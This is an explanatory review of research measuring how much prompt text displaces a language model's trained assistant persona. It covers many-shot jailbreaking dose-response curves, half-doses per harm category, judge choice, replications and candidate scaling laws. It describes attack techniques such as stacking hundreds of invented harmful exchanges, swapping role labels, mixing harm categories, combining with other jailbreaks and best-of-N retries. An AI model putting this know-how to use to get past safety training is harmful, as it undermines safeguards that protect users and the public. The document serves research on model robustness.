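# How much context it takes to displace a language model's trained assistant persona

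## What it means to displace a trained persona, and how the dose is measured

A chat model is a large language model trained to answer as one character, normally a helpful and harmless assistant. This character, the model's assistant persona, is only a default. The right text in the prompt can make the same model, with its weights unchanged, answer as a dead scientist, a sarcastic clerk or an assistant that insults its users. Sometimes a single instruction is enough, sometimes it takes hundreds of examples or a long conversation, and some material has no effect in any quantity that researchers have tried. Researchers can study this as pharmacologists study a drug, by giving known doses of text, recording the responses and plotting one against the other.

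### From predicting text to playing one character

Developers build a chat model in two stages. During pretraining, they feed a neural network a vast body of human writing and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). The resulting base model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given all the tokens so far. To produce text, a program draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the end and repeats. The procedure favours no particular speaker. Half of a politician's speech is likely to continue in the politician's voice, and a quarrel on a web forum is likely to continue with another angry post. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that predicting text this well requires modelling the people in it, including their aims,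 beliefs and habits of speech. They call these modelled characters personas.

A base model can act as a crude assistant if someone writes a script of an assistant answering politely and well, adds a real question at the end, and lets the model continue. Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 version that used fourteen sample conversations. A dose of text produced that assistant, and it lasted only as long as the prompt did.

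Post-training, the second stage, trains the character into the model's weights. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods: fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification of the assistant's behavior. Each makes the developer's preferred replies more probable in the assistant's turns.

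### Why a prompt can call up someone else

After post-training, a model's output still depends on its prompt, as it must for the model to be useful. If a prompt contains several question-and-answer pairs that follow a pattern, and then a new question, the model will often answer according to the pattern. This is in-context learning, which Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes as learning from the prompt alone, without later fine-tuning.

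*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes chat models as playing characters. The opening instructions sketch a character, the model continues in that character, and the conversation then adds to the sketch or overwrites it. In this account, the model maintains a distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far, and each new line narrows the distribution without the model ever settling on one character. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the answerer hasn't picked an object and only gives replies consistent with the earlier ones, so asking for the final answer twice might produce two different objects.

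Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, so their account leaves open how much post-training changes. According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, post-training changes which character is the default and refines that character, but a prompt can still bring out others. Their evidence includes research directly relevant to dose, which found directions in a model's internal activations that encode traits such as "evil" or sycophancy. Both fine-tuning and examples in the prompt move the model along these directions, so training and context seem to act, at least in part, on the same internal representations.

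Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and it fits one kind of attack badly. Optimisation can find near-gibberish strings that make a model comply with harmful requests, even though the strings are not evidence about anyone's character. Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to bugs in how the network simulates the assistant. In-context pressure is the general name for text that pushes a model towards answering as a different character, so it does not include these strings.

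Displacement is a change in how the model answers, and it need not go deeper. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers that detect from a model's activations whether it represents a statement as true. Prompts and biographical facts could make Llama 3.3 70B answer as a historical figure, but which statements it represented as true changed little. Berczi, Kim and colleagues also concede in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (2026) that personas induced by context are largely role-play, because the models often infer that the user wants a particular character and play it.

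### Units of dose

Experimenters measure in-context pressure in shots, facts, turns or tokens. A shot is one example exchange, made up of a question and the answer the replacement character would give. Anil, Durmus and colleagues put up to hundreds of shots in a single prompt in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024). A fact is a short first-person detail about someone the prompt never names, such as a birthplace or a favourite composer. Sturgeon and colleagues used 0 to 32 facts. Studies of live conversation count turns. Tokens measure the length of any of these.

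Shots, facts and conversation turns are hard to convert into one another. A shot shows the unwanted behaviour directly, while a fact is only indirect evidence of who is supposed to be talking. A turn in a live conversation includes the model's own previous reply, so two models given the same user messages do not receive the same dose.

Token count is a poor common measure of dose, because a context's effect depends more on its content than on its length. In experiments by Berczi and colleagues, about six facts about Hitler's life took Llama 3.3 70B halfway to identifying as him, while up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names left its persona essentially unchanged. Their explanation is that the second kind of material doesn't point to a well-known character.

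The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once, also limits the dose. According to Anthropic, typical models had windows of about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, and some had windows of a million or more a year later. A model with a small window can seem resistant to displacement only because nobody could give it a large dose.

### Measures of response

The most direct measure is the harmful-response rate. The experimenter samples many answers at a given dose, and a judge, usually another language model, classifies which ones break with the assistant's trained conduct. Experimenters also give the model yes-or-no personality questions, for instance from a test for psychopathy, or ask it who it is. Sturgeon and colleagues asked for its name, birthplace, era, occupation and most important person, five times each. Lu and colleagues measure the model's position along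 an internal direction that separates the default assistant from other characters.

The remaining measure is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. The experimenter picks a particular answer in advance, has the model compute the probability of that answer given the prompt, and takes minus the natural logarithm:

NLL = −ln P(answer | prompt)

A probability of 1 gives a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0, and a probability of one in a thousand gives about 6.9. Anil and colleagues average the NLL over many target questions and many random draws of examples. They prefer it for studying trends because it shows change even while the behaviour is too rare to appear in a sample.

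Results depend heavily on the measure used. Sturgeon and colleagues applied two measures to the same model at the same doses, averaging over 15 historical personas. The model gave in-character answers about its identity 0.3% of the time with 4 facts in the prompt, 25.1% with 10 and 50.4% with 32. At those three doses, a judge rated how far the model's general outlook matched the persona at 3.2, 13.1 and 30.4 on a scale from 0 to 100. The half-dose, the dose at which the displaced behaviour appears half the time, is therefore about 32 facts for identity. Outlook has no half-dose because a score of 50 means "moderately in character", which is a degree of match rather than a frequency.

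The two measures can rank methods in opposite orders. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that named and described the character scored 100% on identity and 59.0 on outlook, while fine-tuning scored 98.4% on identity and 86.8 on outlook.

The average half-dose of 32 facts in that study describes few of its personas, because famous figures reached 80 to 100% identity adoption and obscure ones stayed at zero. Hitler's half-dose of about six on the same model is consistent with that average. The measured effect also depends on the choice of questions. When Berczi and colleagues scored how well the model's answers aligned with ordinary values, the Hitler facts lowered the score from about 92 to 53 on five questions and from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38, many of which Hitler would have little reason to answer differently.

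### How a straight line becomes an S-curve

Two studies that measure dose the same way can still produce curves with different shapes if one plots negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the other plots probability. For example, if the displaced answer is a single token, such as "yes" to a personality question, and its NLL after *n* shots is 5/*n*, then its probability is e^(−5/*n*).

| Shots | NLL | Probability of the displaced answer |
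|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 37% |
| about 7 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 50 | 0.1 | 90% |

With both axes logarithmic, the plot of NLL against the number of shots is a straight line with no sudden change at any dose, because every doubling of the dose halves the NLL. The probability, plotted on the same logarithmic dose axis, follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at first, steepest around 5 shots, and flatter again near the top. The half-dose, N*, is the number of shots at which the NLL equals ln 2, so N* = 5/ln 2, or about 7.2 shots.

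In this example, the trained persona weakened at a steady rate from the start, though the probabilities alone might suggest that it was stable for a shot or two and then weakened. Sampling hides the early change even more. At one shot, an experimenter who draws 100 answers has about an even chance of seeing no displaced answers. So when Anil and colleagues report an attack that fails at 5 shots and works consistently at 256, the first five shots may still have had an effect.

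An NLL can be converted into a rate only for very short answers. The NLL of a long reply sums the negative log-probabilities of all its tokens, and it covers only one of the many ways to word an insult. Anil and colleagues plot NLLs of 100 or more for specific insulting replies, which corresponds to a probability below 10^−43, on a test where enough shots make the model insult the user nearly every time. The trend in the NLL is still informative for long answers.

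### The persona as a basin

Many researchers picture the assistant persona as a basin of attraction, a term from dynamical systems. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a small push and escapes after a large one. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) count a persona as a basin if the model tends to converge on it and then tends to stay there. They are most confident about the assistant, partly because in one of the conversations that Lu and colleagues studied, the model left that persona only under sustained pressure. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant persona. The two groups thus describe the persona as "sticky" and "loose" based on the same experiments, and these words alone can't establish how easily it is displaced.

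The depth of the basin is the dose needed to move the model out of its assistant persona, usually reported as the half-dose. Depth defined this way can be measured, and the measurement can be wrong. It is specific to a model, a kind of pressure and a measure of response, so displacing the same model's persona can take a large dose of facts but only a small dose of direct instructions.

Convergence, the other condition, needs a separate test. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns and converted each reply into a point in a 384-dimensional space. The conversations started close together and ended in a different region for each model. Their main statistic for this separation is weak. It divides the mean squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the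 spread of the model's own endpoints. They emphasise that this ratio exceeds one for every model, but the algebra of squared distances means it can never be less than one, and two identical clouds of points would give a value of two.

Ko and Geiping's repeat runs are better evidence. With new random seeds, conversations ended in similar regions, and the models stayed separated when the debaters had no assigned sides. They also paired different models, which comes closer to measuring depth. Claude Haiku held its position fairly well and pulled its partners towards it, while GPT-4.1 nano moved easily.

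A low chance of misbehaviour at the start does not imply a deep persona. For example, a model whose NLL is 10/*n*^1.5 gives the displaced answer about 0.005% of the time after one shot, roughly 150 times less often than the model from the table. But its NLL falls faster as examples are added, and its half-dose is about 6 shots, compared with 7 for the model in the table. A test with a bare question or a single example would wrongly rank its persona as the deeper of the two.

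Whether a model returns to its trained persona once the pressure stops is a separate question. The text that displaced the persona stays in the context and continues to affect the model's output. Deleting all of that text is certain to restore the persona, because the model's weights never changed. The informative experiments therefore keep the text and add something after it, or remove only part of it.

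Some studies suggest a pull towards the assistant. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned characters to models and found that the personas faded over long dialogues, with the answers coming to resemble the model's ordinary ones. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models told to be cold grew warmer over 100 turns, and models told to be sarcastic softened, each towards its own default. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes an agent with an assigned persona that suddenly denied being able to talk to its user over Discord, the chat service they were using, and resumed the persona after the user contradicted it. The gradual fading would be explained either by a pull towards the default or by dilution, since one instruction at the top makes up less and less of a growing transcript.

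There is less evidence on how easily a displaced model returns to the assistant persona. Beckmann and Butlin say that a model that has entered an "evil" persona during a conversation is hard to steer back, and cite Berczi and colleagues. But Berczi and colleagues tested reversal on a persona they had fine-tuned into GPT-4.1. Contrary facts in the prompt recovered 68% of the lost alignment when fine-tuning had made two passes through the training data, and only 14% when it had made five. These results show how well context can counteract fine-tuning, but not how firmly a persona holds when context alone produced it.

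*ContextEcho* (2026) reports that in long coding sessions, compaction, in which software replaces the older part of a transcript with a summary, does not reliably undo a drift away from the assistant persona. The model's own past replies may be part of the reason. In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as a "ghost in the machine". They left the transcript unchanged and altered only the stored activations for the model's earlier replies, shifting them towards the assistant. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model gave the ghost answer every time, while the edited model called itself a language model every time.

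## Many-shot prompting: how often the persona gives way as examples are added

Many-shot jailbreaking is the easiest kind of in-context pressure to measure, because an experimenter can add examples one at a time without changing the rest of the prompt. The prompt contains a series of invented exchanges in which an assistant does what the real model's training discourages, followed by a new question. The longer the series, the more often the model tends to answer as the invented assistant would.

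The earliest attacks used few examples. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) cites one in which ten examples raised the harmful-response rate of Vicuna, an open chat model, from 1% to 87%. In 2024, once context windows had grown large enough, Anil and colleagues extended the range to hundreds of examples. Their study is still the main public record of how the rate rises with the number of examples.

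### The original experiment

Anil and colleagues used three test sets. The first contains requests that violate AI developers' usage policies, in four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. A model without harmlessness training wrote about 10,000 of these requests, and the researchers checked 200 per category by hand. The second has yes-or-no questions about malevolent traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. The third has 568 harmless questions that people had written for an assistant, and the persona counts as displaced when the model answers them with insults.

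Claude 2.0, Anthropic's 2023 chat model, judged the replies and was also the main model under test. With about 12 hand-labelled examples in its prompt, it classified each reply as a refusal or a harmful answer. It agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test replies. For the insult questions, it only checked whether a reply contained anything rude or irreverent.

To compare different numbers of examples fairly, the experimenters drew one long series of examples for each test question and made the shorter prompts by cutting exchanges off the front. An 8-shot prompt is therefore the end of the corresponding 205-shot prompt, with the same final question. If they had drawn new questions for each number of examples, a rise between 8 and 205 shots could have come partly from easier questions. The drawback is that prompts of every length share any quirks in the series, so an unlucky draw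 affects the whole curve.

Most of the experiments used only Claude 2.0. The psychopathy experiment also used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. All five date from 2023 and are several generations old. The results apply only to models reached through an API, since the consumer chat applications of the time didn't let users insert an invented dialogue history.

### Half-doses for Claude 2.0

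Anil and colleagues measured these harmful-response rates on the policy-violating requests. The half-doses in the last row are interpolations from their figures.

| Shots | Violent or hateful content | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
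| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |
| Half-dose | above 205 | about 121 | about 93 | about 168 |

For discrimination, the rate rose from 33.2% at 64 shots to 64.5% at 128, and 50% lies 54% of the way between those two rates. On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling of the number of shots is an equal step, this puts the half-dose at 64 × 2^0.54, or about 93 shots. The rate for violent content never reached 50%. If it kept rising at the pace of the last step, it would get there at around 340 shots, but that extrapolates well past the data.

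The half-doses are only approximate. All 36 rates are whole multiples of 1/256, so each presumably comes from 256 answers, which gives a sampling error of about six percentage points either way near the middle of a curve. An error of that size in the 128-shot rate alone could put the half-dose for deception anywhere from about 100 to 140 shots. The order of the categories is probably right, but sampling error could account for a difference of ten or twenty shots.

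At eight shots or fewer, no rate in the table exceeds 1.2%, or three answers in 256, and a judge that errs 2% of the time could produce that many by mistake. But the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful replies was already falling over this range, so the first examples probably had some effect.

Anil and colleagues report no plateau at the highest shot counts. The results for three of the categories fit this, but discrimination rose only three points between 128 and 205 shots, which sampling error could explain. Their claim that the attack works consistently at 256 shots is also too strong for these requests. The table stops at 205 shots, where Claude 2.0 still avoided a harmful answer 27% to 61% of the time, depending on the category.

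The longest prompts ran to nearly 70,000 tokens. If those were the 205-shot prompts, each example took about 340 tokens, and the three measured half-doses come to roughly 32,000 to 57,000 tokens. A 4,000-token window would have held about 12 examples of that length, too few to displace Claude 2.0's assistant persona.

### Insults and personality questions

The share of Claude 2.0's replies that were insulting passed 50% at about 8 shots, less than a tenth of the smallest half-dose in the table, and passed 90% with the longest prompts. The model's half-dose under many-shot prompting therefore ranges from about 8 to more than 205 shots, depending on the behaviour measured.

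Part of this gap comes from the tests. A reply counts as insulting if it contains a single rude phrase, but a harmful answer has to go some way towards fulfilling the dangerous request. Safety training may also contribute, because developers train models heavily to refuse dangerous requests and have less reason to train them against insulting someone who asks about Cantonese opera, one of the questions in the set. Anil and colleagues didn't test this second explanation.

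All five models gave the malevolent answer to the psychopathy questions nearly every time once the prompt contained around 128 shots, although Llama 2's 4,096-token window limited how many shots it could be given. Claude 2.0 did the same on four related traits.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, repeated the personality test on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from the model, which avoids sampling error and the need for a judge. For psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two kinds of moral nihilism, the probability of the in-character answer followed an S-shaped curve that levelled off within 128 examples. The effect therefore carries over to another model. But they picked these traits partly because they expected the whole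 curve to fit in that range, so the results don't show that most behaviours level off so early.

A rate of 50% also means something different on these questions. In the sets that Bigelow and colleagues used, the malevolent character would answer "yes" to half of the statements and "no" to the other half, so a model that answered at random would score 50%. At the half-dose on this test, the model favours neither the assistant's answers nor the malevolent character's. On the dangerous requests, by contrast, a model at its half-dose already gives harmful help half the time.

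### Replications on harmful requests

A separate group within the original team repeated the experiment with its own code. The group used 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful behaviours, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. With 128 examples, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to 31% of the requests. In HarmBench's own results, the best of the other attacks reached 2% on the same model.

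That 31% is well below the 46% average across the four categories at 128 shots in the original experiment. The requests and the judge were both different. Some of HarmBench's categories have few distinct requests to draw examples from, which Anil and colleagues think may have weakened the attack. GPT-4 agreed with HarmBench's labels on 91% of a large sample of replies, and in most of the disagreements only HarmBench had labelled the reply harmful.

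The choice of judge can make a far larger difference than this. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored attacks written in less common languages and got a success rate of 96.0% by matching keywords but 2.7% with a language model as the judge. The number of attempts also matters. When they sampled 100 replies to each unchanged request, the success rate was 50% with the language-model judge. A half-dose is measured on single answers, so someone who can retry may need a much smaller dose.

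*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B with 0 to 48 shots, using three sets of harmful questions and the insults from the original study. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the unwanted replies fell as examples were added. Two language-model judges found prompts with 0 or 4 shots generally ineffective, and on one set of questions 94% of the answers were still appropriate at 4 shots. The model was highly susceptible to the longest prompts, which had 48 shots for three of the sets and 28 for the other.

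If "highly susceptible" means more than half of the answers, the half-dose for this model is between 4 and 48 shots, lower than every half-dose in the table for Claude 2.0. The comparison is rough because the model, questions and judges all differ. The replication isn't fully independent, since Panickssery was also on the original team.

### What moves the curve

The variety of the examples matters when the final question is on another topic. Anil and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 for help with deception after showing it only examples of discrimination, and the attack failed. When they drew the examples from every category except deception, the attack worked about as well as with examples of deception itself. This fits the idea that the model infers a character from the examples. Discriminatory answers suggest someone who is bigoted but not necessarily deceptive, while a mixture of harmful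 answers suggests someone who will answer anything.

Deception was a favourable case, however. In most categories, leaving out the matching examples weakened the attack, although its success rate still rose steadily as examples were added. Matching examples also helped in the HarmBench run, mainly when the prompt contained few examples.

Later studies disagree about whether examples work better when they cover varied topics. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 eight text examples. The harmful-response rate was 26.2% when all eight came from one category and 41.9% when each came from a different category. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found no consistent advantage for mixed topics on Llama and Qwen models. They suggest that their result may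 differ from Anil and colleagues' because their examples came from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues had a model write new ones. If so, part of the benefit of variety may come from showing the model harmful material that its training did not cover.

Speaker labels have a smaller and less certain effect. Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". On the insult questions, each change shifted the height of the curve but had little effect on its steepness. If anything, the changes made the attack more effective, possibly because safety training had used only the standard labels.

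Measurements of the model's activations suggest why new labels don't protect it. The researchers averaged activations over 1,000 conversations to find a direction that separates user labels from assistant labels. They then replaced the labels with unrelated words. Within the first few exchanges, the activations at each new label matched the correct role, even in conversations where they had first matched the opposite one. The model can apparently infer its role from the pattern of the dialogue.

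The result was different on Llama 3.1 8B. When Ackerman and Panickssery replaced the model's special role markers with invented ones, harmful answers disappeared on three of their four test sets, even with the most shots. The curve of NLL against shots became flatter on all three sets of harmful questions, but its slope on insults did not change, as in the original study by Anil and colleagues. That study tested role markers only on insults, so its finding may not extend to dangerous requests.

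Spreading the examples over separate conversation turns also makes a modest difference. When Zhang and colleagues did this with eight examples on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the rate fell from 53.1% to 47.1%.

A half-dose measured with examples alone overstates how many examples a determined attacker would need, because other attack methods can reduce the number. When Anil and colleagues combined many-shot prompting with another published method that uses ordinary wording, the harmful-response rate on regulated goods rose at every number of examples. Such combinations raised the HarmBench result from 31% to around 40%. Adding an optimised nonsense string had a large effect when the prompt contained no examples, but a much smaller one when it contained many.

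### Number of examples or length of prompt

Kim and colleagues found that longer prompts do not always produce more harmful responses. They tested models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, using 50 questions that models had refused when asked directly. When the prompt began by telling the model to be helpful, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. When it began by telling the model to take on an unrestricted role, the harmful-response rate peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum. A curve with that shape may cross 50% several times or never, so it can't be summarized by a single prompt length at which half the responses are harmful.

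Kim and colleagues then kept the role instruction and varied what filled the prompt. At a given length, using many short examples or fewer long ones made little difference, except to the point at which the rate began to fall. On the Llama models, harmless question-and-answer pairs raised the rate as much as harmful ones or more, and so did meaningless filler text. These results don't fit the idea that the model infers a harmful character from the examples, because harmless answers are not evidence of one. They conclude that length itself is the main factor, and that long contexts make safety behaviour inconsistent.

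Length can't fully explain the Claude 2.0 results, because examples of discrimination didn't produce deception when the same number of varied examples did. The Llama and Qwen results are harder to interpret because the role instruction is itself a strong in-context pressure. The filler may have changed how much the model followed that instruction without displacing the persona by itself.

A comparison by Kim and colleagues suggests that training partly explains this. In Llama 3.1 8B before instruction tuning, harmful examples raised the rate of harmful responses and harmless ones did not, as in-context learning would predict. In the tuned version, harmful examples had less effect and harmless ones had more. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, which may have reduced the effect of harmful examples without fixing other weaknesses of long prompts.

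The conflict with Ackerman and Panickssery is harder to resolve, because both groups tested Llama 3.1 8B. As Kim and colleagues added harmful examples, the NLL of harmful replies fell steadily, but the harmful-response rate stayed near zero over most of the range. Ackerman and Panickssery, however, found the model highly susceptible by 48 shots. One likely reason is that Kim and colleagues kept only questions that models clearly refused at the start. On such questions, the NLL may have to fall a long way before any sampled answers are harmful.

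### Models from 2025 and 2026

Few many-shot curves for recent models are public. Zhang and colleagues provide one, which uses text examples and covers models including GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it stops at 12 examples.

| Harmful examples | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8% | 19.3% | 21.5% |
| 4 | 29.2% | 37.6% | 43.5% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 40.1% | 53.1% |
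| 12 | 46.9% | 50.5% | 61.7% |

By interpolation, the half-dose is about 6 examples for Qwen3-VL-8B and 12 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 did not quite reach 50%. These results don't show that the three models are much easier to displace than Claude 2.0, which gave almost no harmful answers at 8 shots, because Zhang and colleagues also altered the examples and the final question with an adversarial method. That is why GPT-5.4 gave harmful answers 10.8% of the time with no examples. With the number of examples fixed at eight, stronger alterations raised its rate from 35.7% to 51.6%.

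The comparison between 0 and 12 examples is more informative because the strength of the alterations stayed the same. Twelve examples added 36 percentage points on GPT-5.4, so examples in the prompt can still shift a 2026 model when something else has already weakened its resistance.

Zhang and colleagues also mixed harmful and harmless examples. On GPT-5.4, adding four harmless examples to four harmful ones barely changed the rate, from 29.2% to 28.6%. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, the harmless examples lowered the rate more, from 37.6% to 30.1%. These results are hard to reconcile with a simple count of evidence for and against a character, in which each harmless example should offset some of the effect of the harmful ones.

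*Involuntary In-Context Learning* reports a harmful-response rate of 0% on GPT-5.4 with plain, unaltered examples, although the same content in another form did get harmful answers. It attributes the zero to developers having hardened recent models against a few harmful examples in the prompt. That may be true, but Claude 2.0 would have looked almost as hardened in 2023. Its rates were at most 1.2% with up to 8 shots, and its half-doses were 93 shots or more. Telling the two models apart would require testing GPT-5.4 with 100 or more plain examples. A million-token context window would hold nearly 3,000 examples of the length Anil and colleagues appear to have used.

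## The mathematical shape of the curve

To read a half-dose off measured rates, researchers must first run prompts long enough to displace the persona. With a formula for the curve, they could forecast the half-dose from small doses. A formula would also separate two reasons why one persona is harder to displace than another: the displaced behaviour may be less likely at the start, or the model may learn less from each example. Researchers have proposed four main formulas, which are hard to tell apart on existing data but can give very different half-doses when extrapolated to larger doses.

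### The power law and its bounded version

Anil and colleagues describe the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the displaced answer after *n* shots with a power law:

NLL = C·n^(−α) + K

C is the height of the curve above its floor after one shot, so it sets the intercept. The exponent α is the speed at which the model learns from added examples. K is the floor, which the NLL approaches as the number of examples grows. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line with slope −α on log-log axes. A positive K makes the line flatten towards the right.

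For a one-token answer, setting the NLL to ln 2 gives the half-dose:

N* = (C / (ln 2 − K))^(1/α)

The 5/*n* curve used earlier, with a half-dose of about 7 shots, is the case C = 5, α = 1 and K = 0. Lowering α to 0.5 raises the half-dose to 52 shots. Keeping α at 1 and raising the floor, K, to 0.3 gives a half-dose of 13 shots. If the floor is ln 2 or more, the displaced answer never reaches 50%, however long the prompt.

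The power law breaks down at very small doses. At zero shots it gives an infinite NLL, which would mean that the displaced answer is impossible without examples, and real models always give it some probability. Anil and colleagues therefore also tried a bounded power law:

NLL = C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

At zero shots this equals C + K, which is finite. The new parameter, n_c, marks where the curve bends. Well below n_c shots the NLL barely moves, and well above it the curve falls like an ordinary power law. The bounded version matched psychopathy questions well on an older family of Anthropic models, even at small doses. Anil and colleagues concede that it may do so only because it has an extra parameter. (They also extended it to include model size.)

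### How straight the lines are

The main evidence for the power law is that many-shot results look straight on logarithmic axes. This evidence is weaker when the negative log-likelihood (NLL) falls only a little, because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a narrow range. On the plot for the four categories of dangerous requests, the vertical axis covers only about 400 to 560 for 1 to 64 shots.

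Suppose that the NLL falls across that whole range, from 560 at 1 shot to 400 at 64. If it followed a power law without a floor, it would be 473 at 8 shots. If it instead fell by the same amount with every doubling of the number of shots, it would be 480. Telling the two apart would take measurements accurate to about 1%. The plots for insulting replies also span well under a factor of two.

Some of the fall in NLL may have little to do with the persona. The NLL of a long answer also drops when the model learns the usual length, layout and phrasing of the example answers, even if the model is no more likely to comply.

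The yes-or-no personality questions are a much better test, because the answers are short and the NLL falls by several powers of ten. For all five models that Anil and colleagues tested on these questions, the NLL followed a straight line once the prompt contained enough shots. But most of that line lies below an NLL of 0.1, where the model already gives the malevolent answer more than 90% of the time. The power law is therefore best supported at doses that have already displaced the persona, and less well supported near the half-dose, which lies at a higher NLL, closer to where the curve bends.

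In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker repeats a request in many randomly altered forms until one succeeds. Earlier studies reported that failures fall as a power of the number of attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) measured the exponent over short stretches of the curve and found that it rose from 0.1 at 2 attempts to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of levelling off. This is evidence against a power law, since a true power law without a floor has the same exponent on every stretch. The result doesn't refute the many-shot power law, which concerns the number of examples rather than attempts, but the same check would be informative there.

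### A toy model with an exponent of −1

To explain why a power law might arise at all, Anil and colleagues analysed a much simplified transformer, the type of neural network behind chat models. It works in three steps:

1. Early layers condense each example into a vector (a list of numbers) stored at the example's last token.
2. One attention head, a component that copies information between positions in the text, gives every example equal weight and averages their vectors.
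3. The remaining layers combine this average with the final question and produce the answer.

The average of *n* randomly chosen vectors differs from its long-run value by an amount that shrinks as 1/√n. These errors are equally likely to point in opposite directions, so their linear effect on the success rate cancels out on average. The remaining effect is proportional to the squared error, which shrinks as 1/n. The expected success rate and the NLL therefore both approach their limits as power laws with exponent −1.

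For example, if the success rate is 1 minus the squared error, and a single example has an average squared error of 0.5, then the expected shortfall at n shots is 0.5/n, or 5 percentage points at 10 shots and 0.5 at 100.

Anil and colleagues describe a second way to get the same exponent. Attention heads usually give some weight to the marker at the start of the text. As the number of examples n grows, the marker's share of attention shrinks roughly as 1/n, and its influence on the answer shrinks with it.

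The main difficulty for this explanation is the exponent, which is always −1 in the toy model, whereas Anil and colleagues fit different exponents to different models. A line from 560 to 400 over 64 shots has a slope of only −0.08. Adding a floor to the toy model doesn't help, because a 1/n curve with a floor near 400 would complete almost nine tenths of its fall by 8 shots and then go flat, so it would not look straight. On personality questions, a thousandfold fall between 1 and 128 shots would need an average slope of about −1.4, which is too steep for the toy model.

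The calculation also holds only when there are already many examples, so it doesn't describe the early part of the curve, where an unlikely behaviour first becomes common. It doesn't explain why more examples should raise the success rate either, because the 1/n term can be positive or negative depending on how the later layers respond. It also assumes that the model weights every example equally, but a real model can attend more to examples that resemble the final question.

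Other exponents could come from averaging over unequal cases. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) considers a learner that masters each situation by encountering it. If all situations are equally common, the unmastered share falls exponentially. If a few are common and many are rare, with the *k*-th most common appearing in proportion to 1/k^(1+β), the share falls as a power law because the rare ones take so long to learn. The exponent is β/(1+β), which can be anything between 0 and 1. This analysis concerns training data, but similar arithmetic applies to an average over test questions whose individual curves fall at different speeds. The average could then follow a power law even if no single question does.

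### Laws based on accumulating evidence

The other two laws start from the idea that the model weighs up which character is speaking. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, work out what an ideal reasoner would do. Such a reasoner begins with a prior probability for each possible source of the text and updates it by Bayes' theorem after each example. With two sources, the displaced character (+) and the assistant (−), the probability of the displaced answer after *n* shots is

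P(n) = (ρ₊·P₊^(kn+1) + ρ₋·P₋^(kn+1)) / (ρ₊·P₊^(kn) + ρ₋·P₋^(kn))

The priors ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the probabilities of each source before any examples. P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that each source would produce the kind of answer shown in an example. The learning efficiency, *k*, measures how much a single example counts, because examples vary in length and informativeness, and a real model may adjust more or less after one example than a single ideal update would require.

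Suppose the character replacing the assistant would give each answer shown 80% of the time, and the assistant would give it 20% of the time. At an efficiency of 1, each example then multiplies the odds in favour of the new character by 4. If those odds start at 1 to 999, five examples multiply them by 1,024 and bring them to about even. At an efficiency of 0.05, the same shift takes 100 examples.

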